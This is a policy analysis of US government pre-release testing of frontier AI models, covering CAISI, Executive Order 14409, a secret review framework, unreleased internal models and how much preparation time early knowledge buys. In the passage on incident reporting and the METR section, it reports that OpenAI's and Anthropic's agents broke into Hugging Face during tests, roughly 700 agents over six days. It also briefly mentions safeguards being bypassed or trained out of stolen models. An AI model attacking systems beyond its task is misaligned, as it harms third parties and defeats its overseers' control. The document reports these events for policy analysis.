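The Commerce Department started testing models with their developers' permission. In August 2024, its AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

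On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

Developers often give CAISI a version of a model with its safeguards reduced or removed. Tests of the public version may show only how well it refuses. Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within days, and a spy who stole a model's parameters could probably train the refusals out of it. To know what such people would gain, officials need to see what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

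The agreements cover only companies that sign them, and a developer can offer a model late or decide that it is not "major." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, notes that the original agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for publishing results. The figure of 40 evaluations is also hard to interpret because CAISI's announcement does not give separate counts for tests before and after release, or mention any danger CAISI found that the developer had missed.

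Outsiders may now learn even less. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the White House about a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praises the center's public work exposing serious security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and asks the administration to let it keep publishing where possible. Cleared officials can still read unpublished results, but most of the hospitals, banks and software makers that have to prepare for a new model can't, nor can researchers who might notice a mistake in the tests.

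CAISI's position in the government has also become less clear. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made it the industry's main point of contact for testing, but four weeks after the May announcement, Trump gave the most urgent kind of testing to other agencies.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmark, or standard test, of hacking ability. The NSA's director uses it to designate covered frontier models, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate," so a company is not guaranteed to see its own result.

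The other was a voluntary framework for cooperation. Under the Federal Register text, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners." The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. In return, the government has to protect the developer's secrets and guard against leaks by its own staff.

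The 30 days end when the first trusted outside partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. If the order had applied to Mythos and the April 7 release to selected organizations had ended the period, officials could have begun testing around March 8. But a few customers were already trying the model by March 26. The period would have started and ended earlier if they counted as "trusted partners", which the order does not define.

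The order also sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum, so a developer could hand over a model two days before release and still comply. CIO Dive reported that an earlier draft, from May, would have allowed up to 90 days, but technology executives and some of Trump's advisers thought that was too long.

Section 3(c) bars using these provisions to require a license or any other government permission to develop or release a model. Under a later clause, the order gives no one a right they can enforce in court, so a company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model cannot use the order to challenge the decision.

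Other provisions deal with acting on what officials learn. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These measures come closer than anything else in the Mythos response to the warning office that the Defense Science Board wanted in 2009. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new money and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

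Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't run it on its own model and may not know whether the model is covered until it talks to the government. Companies wanted to know early whether the models they were building were likely to qualify, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Secrecy helps prevent companies from training a model to do well or badly on the test, but it also means that the channel works best for developers who are already in regular contact with officials.

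The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centers take no money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model qualifies. They are less independent of the government, because they work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Still, a second group of cleared experts could find a bad test question, and published criteria would help a hospital or utility decide whether to apply.

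### The framework nobody can read

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline and reviewed it in Washington on August 4 with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. It then declined to publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The order classifies the benchmark and its threshold, but not the framework.

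Even the companies have no copy of the final version. Axios reported in September that officials did not let people at the meeting scan or photograph it, so the industry is working largely from memory. The public knows about it only through people who were briefed on it.

By their account, the framework defines a covered model as a closed one, which users can't download, with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define which abilities or risks qualify. One person told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean." During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log who did. Officials from several agencies would take part, according to Axios.

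At the meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions. Testers would then examine nearly the same product customers would use and waste less time on faults the developer was about to fix. But officials would get little warning beyond the review period, and could learn of a model's abilities months after the company's staff did.

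The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend. The framework reportedly says nothing in it should restrict them after release. This changes little for Chinese models, because Chinese companies were unlikely to hand over their work anyway. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy said the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for them.

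An American open-weight model is as secret as a closed one before its release, but nobody can withdraw it afterward. A preview would therefore be more useful for an open model than for one like Fable, which Anthropic took offline in an evening. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the administration worries more about a few closed companies dominating AI than about Chinese competition. That would explain leaving open models unrestricted after release, but officials could have done so and still asked to test them beforehand.

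The framework also reportedly has no process for companies to publicly report real-world harm caused by an unreleased model. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar break-ins by its own models. An incident report cannot prevent the first accident, but it can reveal an ability that no planned test checked for. According to Axios, existing state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face, while the EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

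In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy favors the largest developers, since officials had mostly left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). A White House official told Axios that work with the industry to carry out the framework was continuing. The framework was still unpublished on October 13 (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, in the legal publication Lawfare), and it appears to have remained so in early December.

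### What the NSA wants

"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He did not name the companies the NSA was talking to or say whether any had given it an unreleased model, so his remarks don't establish that the program was operating.

NSA "access" to a model could mean using it through the company's service like any other customer, installing a copy on government computers, or receiving a version for testing. An analyst with an ordinary account would learn much less about a model's hidden abilities than one who could remove its safeguards and run it thousands of times.

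The NSA also wants to use the models. In a June 5 memorandum, the president told intelligence and defense agencies to get the most advanced ones to their staff without delay. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

The NSA's experience using models should make it a better judge of them, because people who use a model for difficult work every day often understand it better than people who only test it. But using models also gives the agency conflicting interests. If a model finds a flaw in software that both Americans and Chinese use, one part of the NSA may want to repair the flaw and another may want to exploit it. The order requires the director to consult CISA, whose job is defense, but the director makes the designation.

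### Models that stay inside the company

The largest gap concerns models that a company has no plans to release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, called this gap the "undisclosed-models loophole" in July 2026. It estimates that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

Executive Order 14409 ties the timing of government access to a planned release to partners, so if a company plans no release, the 30 days never begin. The order lets developers ask about models "under development," but America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* finds it unclear whether this includes any access or testing, or at what stage. The June export controls had a similar gap. They named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so Anthropic's foreign employees could in principle have kept using a stronger successor. Some reports suggested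 that such a model finished training late that month.

A company may also go years without releasing a model. Safe Superintelligence, founded by the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, has never released one, and the institute writes that the government cannot see any of its work.

The institute's worry about theft is persuasive. If a foreign intelligence service stole an internal model that American defenders had never seen, it would have better tools than anyone protecting the country's networks. The institute's worry about foreign employees is less persuasive. It estimates that Chinese nationals may make up as much as half of the researchers at the top companies, but gives no example of one using an internal model to attack anyone.

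It offers the administration three options.

| Option | What would change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the voluntary framework | Agencies would read "under development" to include access to internal models | Companies could still decline |
| Require access | Top companies would have to submit covered models, or likely ones, to several agencies | The president would need a legal basis |
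| Require or invite regular reports | Companies would report, perhaps monthly, on their best internal models | Officials would see the company's figures, not the model |

Under the first two options, a company would have to share a model as soon as it matched or beat the best model already available inside the company on the classified benchmark. The institute wants to stop developers from avoiding disclosure by changing a model slightly or promising not to release that version. The aim is sensible, but a model improves throughout its training, so a company could set a new internal record every few days and have to submit a model to the government each time. Requiring a minimum improvement or setting a fixed date for testing would make the rule usable.

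The first option is the easiest to adopt because it needs only a new reading of the order. It would probably work for companies that already cooperate, but would do little about one that preferred to stay quiet. The second would give officials the most information, but the institute does not name a law that would let the president demand access to a model. The government has used the Defense Production Act to demand information, but a court might see demanding the model itself as a much larger step. Keeping more copies of a model would also make it easier to steal, and the Congressional Research Service already warns that sensitive details about models could make federal systems a target.

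Regular reports would give officials less detail but solve their first problem, which is finding out that a model exists. The institute suggests including test scores, the computing power used internally, and weaknesses in the model and the systems it runs on. If the president made such reports compulsory, he would restore much of what he abolished in 2025, but the requirement would depend on a model's abilities instead of computing power. Compulsory reporting looks like the best of the three options, provided officials could test a model after a worrying report.

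Officials would need to know the model's tasks as well as its scores. A report based on the task-based definition that Charnock, Moreno and colleagues prefer would let them distinguish a model that drafts emails from one that trains its successor or maintains the company's core systems. They would also need to know which safeguards the company had removed for its staff.

Laws that refer to "deployment" may not cover models used only inside the company that developed them. California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, so duties that begin with deployment don't apply to a model used only by its developer. The law covers internal use through separate provisions, including quarterly risk summaries sent to state officials. The EU's AI Act is less clear. Its rules for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the market, and its preamble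 exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue either way about whether this exemption covers an internal model that writes the code for its public products.

A discussion draft in Congress, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

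### Whether voluntary access has become licensing

Some critics think the government already has more power over models than the order states. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner argues that the administration now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who can use it early and when the public can have it. Conner also wrote the October article in Lawfare, so the two pieces present one person's argument.

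His best evidence is the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On June 26, two weeks after Lutnick's letter forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, OpenAI wrote that it was releasing the model first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to let everyone use the model immediately. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release, and OpenAI released the model to everyone the next day, 13 days later than planned.

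Some people who favor light regulation also object. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, said a company cannot opt out of having its model labeled a covered frontier model, since the NSA decides that "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest," Breaking Defense (2026) reported. Koopman added that the company can still decline to provide access. But it would be refusing officials who had just declared its model unusually dangerous, and it would be aware of what Lutnick did in June.

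The government says the program is voluntary, and the order's text supports this. No clause penalizes a developer for staying out, and section 3(c) is explicit about licenses. The GPT-5.6 delay also came more than a month before officials finished the framework, so it is evidence of how they behaved in June rather than how the framework works. Google gave the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in July, and Forlini's account mentions no delay.

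For a few companies with leading closed models, though, Conner's description is mostly right. If Leicht is right that they will now ask before every release, they are in effect applying for a license. "Licensing system" overstates the controls on the rest of the industry. Developers of open-weight models face no review under the framework, and the NSA will probably never contact many companies with weaker models. A company can also train a model and use it internally without asking anyone.

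A formal license would also give companies some protection they now lack. An agency that issues licenses normally has to publish its criteria, explain a refusal and defend it in court. Conner fears that a president could use the present system to favor a company he had invested in, or to give one political party's committee early access to a model before an election. He offers no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did, because the framework is secret and the trusted partners are chosen privately.

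Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to stop a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. His proposal would address the abuse of power, but it would not by itself give officials information about what companies are building.

The rule proposed in 2024 would have required companies to report on their models and answer questions, but not to get permission before releasing them. A similar law today could cover internal models without giving the NSA or the Commerce Department any new power over when they are released. Developers might still treat a report as a request for approval while Lutnick can shut down a model with a letter, so they would probably report more frankly if Congress also limited that power.

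## How much preparation time early knowledge buys

If companies had to report their internal models, officials would hear about some dangerous abilities weeks or months sooner. Whether that is soon enough depends on when hostile users get the same abilities and how long it takes to get ready for them. The preparation margin combines all three:

preparation margin = date hostile users get the capability − date the government learns of it − time needed to prepare.

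If the margin is positive, defenders finish preparing before attackers can use the capability, but if it is negative, attackers can use it for a time on targets that are not ready. Visibility changes only when the government learns of the capability. It does not slow down rival developers, and defenders still have to install software updates.

The preparation time gained from early knowledge is easiest to estimate for hacking, because several organizations measure how well AI models hack and software makers publish some of the flaws they fix.

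### The head start inside companies

The America First Policy Institute estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, but it does not explain how it reached that figure. Its main example suggests a longer lead. OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model in December 2024 and released it four months later, and OpenAI staff must have had some version before the announcement.

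Companies have kept other models from the public for more than two months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) describes an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a leading mathematics competition by August 2025 but was still months from release. In 2026, a few outside customers were testing Claude Mythos more than ten weeks before the public got a closely related model.

These cases show how long a company withheld one model. That period can exaggerate the company's lead in ability, because it may meanwhile release another model that is nearly as good. To calculate the lead, officials would need test scores for internal models and the date each became available to most of the staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave both to the independent testers at METR in the fall of 2026. The data included models that Anthropic never released.

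The lead has probably grown since early 2026. The institute expects it to widen because companies now give new models to trusted defenders before releasing them to the public. AI Frontiers adds a commercial reason, which is that a model that speeds up AI research is worth more to its developer if competitors cannot use it.

### How soon open models catch up

Nobody can cut off attackers who run an open-weight model on their own computers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in which the model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. It is therefore reasonable to estimate that hostile users get a capability when an open-weight model that matches the original is released, unless someone has already stolen the original.

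Two organizations have estimated how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models at hacking. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in *Open-weight models* on October 16, 2026, that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the combined score for hacking ability that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests on slightly older models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

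| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so Epoch AI's higher figure in October does not mean that the lag had started to grow again. CAISI gave no figure in months in its overall assessment of GLM-5.2, but it similarly judged that the model was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, though still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

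The lag can disappear on a single test. GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both on ExploitBench, which also tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. An official planning a defense should care most about the test closest to what an attacker would need to do.

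Attackers are already using such models. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found that open-source AI agents were used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Running a model is also getting cheaper. According to jyn.dev's *A year to fix security*, almost anyone with some savings can run a smaller version of GLM-5.3 day and night.

### How long preparation takes

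Preparing for better hackers mostly means fixing software. Someone has to find each flaw, write a fix and test it. Then everyone who uses the software has to install it.

AI has greatly shortened the early steps for at least one large program. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to much more capable models and to engineers getting better at steering them and filtering out useless results. A small software company with the same model might not have the staff to repair flaws nearly as fast.

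A better model does less to speed up the installation of fixes. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after it releases a fix, because some users are slow to update. A factory or power plant may have to shut equipment down to update it.

Installing repairs slowly has also become more dangerous, because a repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic tried Mythos Preview on 18 recent Firefox repairs, and the model built eight working attacks on its own. Given 21 repairs to the core of Windows but not the source code, it built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. On October 29, 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could do similar work. For roughly $1,000 each, it produced attacks on six Firefox releases from repairs that developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

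Preparation is therefore complete only when users have installed the patch. Until then, they may be in more danger than before it was published. Installation might take a few weeks for a browser and much longer for hospital machines, so any single figure for a whole country is an assumption.

### A worked example

Suppose a company finishes training a model at month 0 and releases it to the public at month 2. An equally capable open-weight model appears at month 8.5, six and a half months after the release, a lag in the middle of Epoch AI's range. Preparation takes seven months.

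| When the government learns | Margin if hostile users wait for the open-weight model | Margin if they steal the original at month 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 2, at release | 8.5 − 2 − 7 = −0.5 months | 1 − 2 − 7 = −8 months |
| Month 1 | 8.5 − 1 − 7 = 0.5 months | 1 − 1 − 7 = −7 months |
| Month 0 | 8.5 − 0 − 7 = 1.5 months | 1 − 0 − 7 = −6 months |

If no one steals the model, a government that learns about it at release finishes preparing two weeks too late. If the government learns a month earlier, it finishes two weeks early. The 30-day access period in Executive Order 14409 allows roughly that much notice if trusted partners and the public get the model at the same time. Learning about the model when training ends gives the government another month.

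The example makes early knowledge look more decisive than it usually would be. Learning at month 0 instead of month 2 lets the government finish on time rather than late only if preparation takes between 6.5 and 8.5 months. If preparation takes five months, the government can wait for the public release and still finish in time, and if it takes a year, the government will finish late even if it learns at month 0.

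The result is also sensitive to the open-weight lag. If the lag were four months, AISI's lowest figure, the open-weight model would appear at month 6, and the three margins would be −3, −2 and −1 months. Early knowledge of this finished model can gain at most two months, which is less than the three-month width of AISI's range.

Early knowledge still helps when the margin is negative. If defenders make repairs at a steady pace and the open-weight model appears at month 6, those who learned at release will have finished about 57% of the work by then, compared with about 86% for those who learned at month 0. The country would still finish late, but attackers would find far fewer open targets.

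Officials could also learn about a model before its training ends, as they would have under the reporting rule proposed in 2024. That could gain them more than two months of preparation. But nobody can use an unfinished model to find every flaw the finished one will find, so much of the early preparation would have to be general, such as hiring staff or replacing old equipment.

### If someone steals the model

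If the model is stolen at month 1, every margin in the example becomes negative. Even the government that learned about the model at month 0 has had only one month to prepare, and the one that waited for the release learns about it a month after the thieves have it. Officials may also not know about the theft and keep planning for month 8.5.

In this example, preventing the theft protects seven and a half months, from month 1 to month 8.5, which is almost four times the most that early knowledge can gain. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* (Covino and Delaney) describes the theft of internal models as the main danger to American interests and proposes that the government help companies guard them.

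AI Frontiers gives some reason to think the companies need the help. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. A 2024 framework from RAND has five levels of security for AI developers, and the fifth is meant to withstand the world's most capable attackers. Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 model, released in 2025, met the second level.

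The highest level of security would cost more than any one company could easily afford, and the precautions would slow the company's research. AI Frontiers suggests that the government share intelligence about foreign hackers and stage mock attacks on the companies. These measures would complement early access.

Hostile users can sometimes bypass the model's safeguards instead of stealing it. If they bypassed all of them on the day of release, the date in the formula would be month 2, and the margins would be −7 to −5 months. A partial bypass would do less harm, and the company could still withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

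### What access cannot reveal

In the formula, the government learns of a capability on a single day, but officials can have a model for weeks without finding out everything it can do. Testers can run only a sample of tasks, and a model that fails to break into one test network may succeed on a network with a different weakness.

A model can also become more useful after the test, without anyone training a new one from scratch. Mozilla's results improved partly because its engineers built better tools around the models. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training, according to a company statement quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). An official who read CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 would have learned what that version could do, but not how much Z.ai would improve on it by training the same base model further.

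Testers may also have too little computing power. Forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), estimates very roughly that AI companies use 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as ordinary users do. A company that runs thousands of copies of a model on a problem may get results that a small team of testers would never see.

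A company also cannot report what it does not know. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, it mentioned one internal model (Shivam, 2026). According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the company published a fuller account alongside outside reports on August 26 but still left some matters undisclosed.

Three researchers wrote one of the outside reports, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), after working at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They found that about 700 agents (copies of a model working on their own) attacked Hugging Face over six days in July. Earlier accounts had put the number at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

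OpenAI therefore knew about the break-in by the time of its July disclosure, and knew its scale by August 26. Officials learned both facts no later than the public did. If OpenAI's July statement reflected everything it knew at the time, even an honest report to the government then would have understated the number of agents by a factor of several hundred.

A rule requiring companies to report such incidents immediately would still be useful, because officials could have begun asking questions in July. But officials would have needed to treat the first report as provisional and send their own investigators. Outside researchers needed only six days on site to help establish what had happened, while software repairs can take months.

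### What METR found at Anthropic

A company may also know more than it publishes. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

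METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public wording was consistent with that number but did not show how close it was to two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on November 5, almost four months later. Officials who relied on public documents would have waited about twice as long as the two-month head start in the example.

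In May, METR (2026) had already found that the same section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were not detailed enough.

METR also made its own estimate of Anthropic's pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. The team did not ask to try the unreleased models. Most of its members concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

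The estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable methods gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, scores had risen only 1.4 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration.

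Mowshowitz, an AI commentator who thinks the findings are cause for great alarm, argues that someone who looked only at public models could have seen Mythos as a single jump in otherwise steady progress. He thinks that explanation no longer works once the newer internal models are included. An official who watches only public releases could therefore misjudge both how good models are and how fast they are improving.

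Faster progress makes each month of delay matter more. At twice the old pace, a two-month lead covers as much improvement as a four-month lead did before. Preparations may also overlap. If an important new model appeared every three months and each took seven months to prepare for, the government would always be preparing for at least two at once. The effect on the open-weight lag is harder to predict, because open-weight developers can also use AI to speed up their research.

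Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Redaction was much less of a problem in METR's earlier study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

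Anthropic said the redacted details could help other developers move faster. That is a plausible reason to withhold them from the public, since a Chinese developer could use them to catch up sooner, leaving the US less time to prepare, but it is a weak reason to withhold them from American officials with security clearances. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, partly to get the full report.

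Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, Brinsa reports. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic deserves credit for giving METR access, since nobody outside the company would otherwise have known how cautious the August wording was. But Anthropic decided what METR could publish and, partway through, dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

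### Using the time

The government gains nothing from an early report if the office that receives it doesn't pass it on. Its first need is a way to get the model to the people who repair software. Suppose that finding and fixing flaws takes three of the seven months in the example, and that defenders with access to the model can do it in one, which cuts preparation to five months. A government that learned of the model only at release but gave its defenders access would then have a margin of 1.5 months, the same as one that learned at month 0 but couldn't give them access.

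The agencies need that access quickly. CISA reportedly waited about two months for access to Mythos, and a delay that long would cancel the entire gain from learning at month 0. The agencies also need staff who can tell a serious flaw from a trivial one, because a model that reports thousands of flaws can overwhelm the people who have to fix them.

Officials then have to help get repairs installed. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment suggests that developers should ship a repair as soon as possible after publishing it. The government could warn hospitals and utilities in advance to have staff ready on the day a repair for their software comes out. Some machines will not get a repair in time, and their owners may need to disconnect them from the internet or prepare to work without them.

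Preparation also costs money. According to jyn.dev, Project Glasswing and a similar program called Daybreak both became commercial products after their initial funding. A bank can probably afford such a service, but a rural hospital may not be able to, and Executive Order 14409 provides no new money to help it.

Officials will have to commit some of this money while they are still unsure what the model can do. Under the cost test for warnings, they should start with cheap steps, such as listing which systems run old software. They would need the budget and legal authority before the report arrived, because the margin in the example is only a few weeks.
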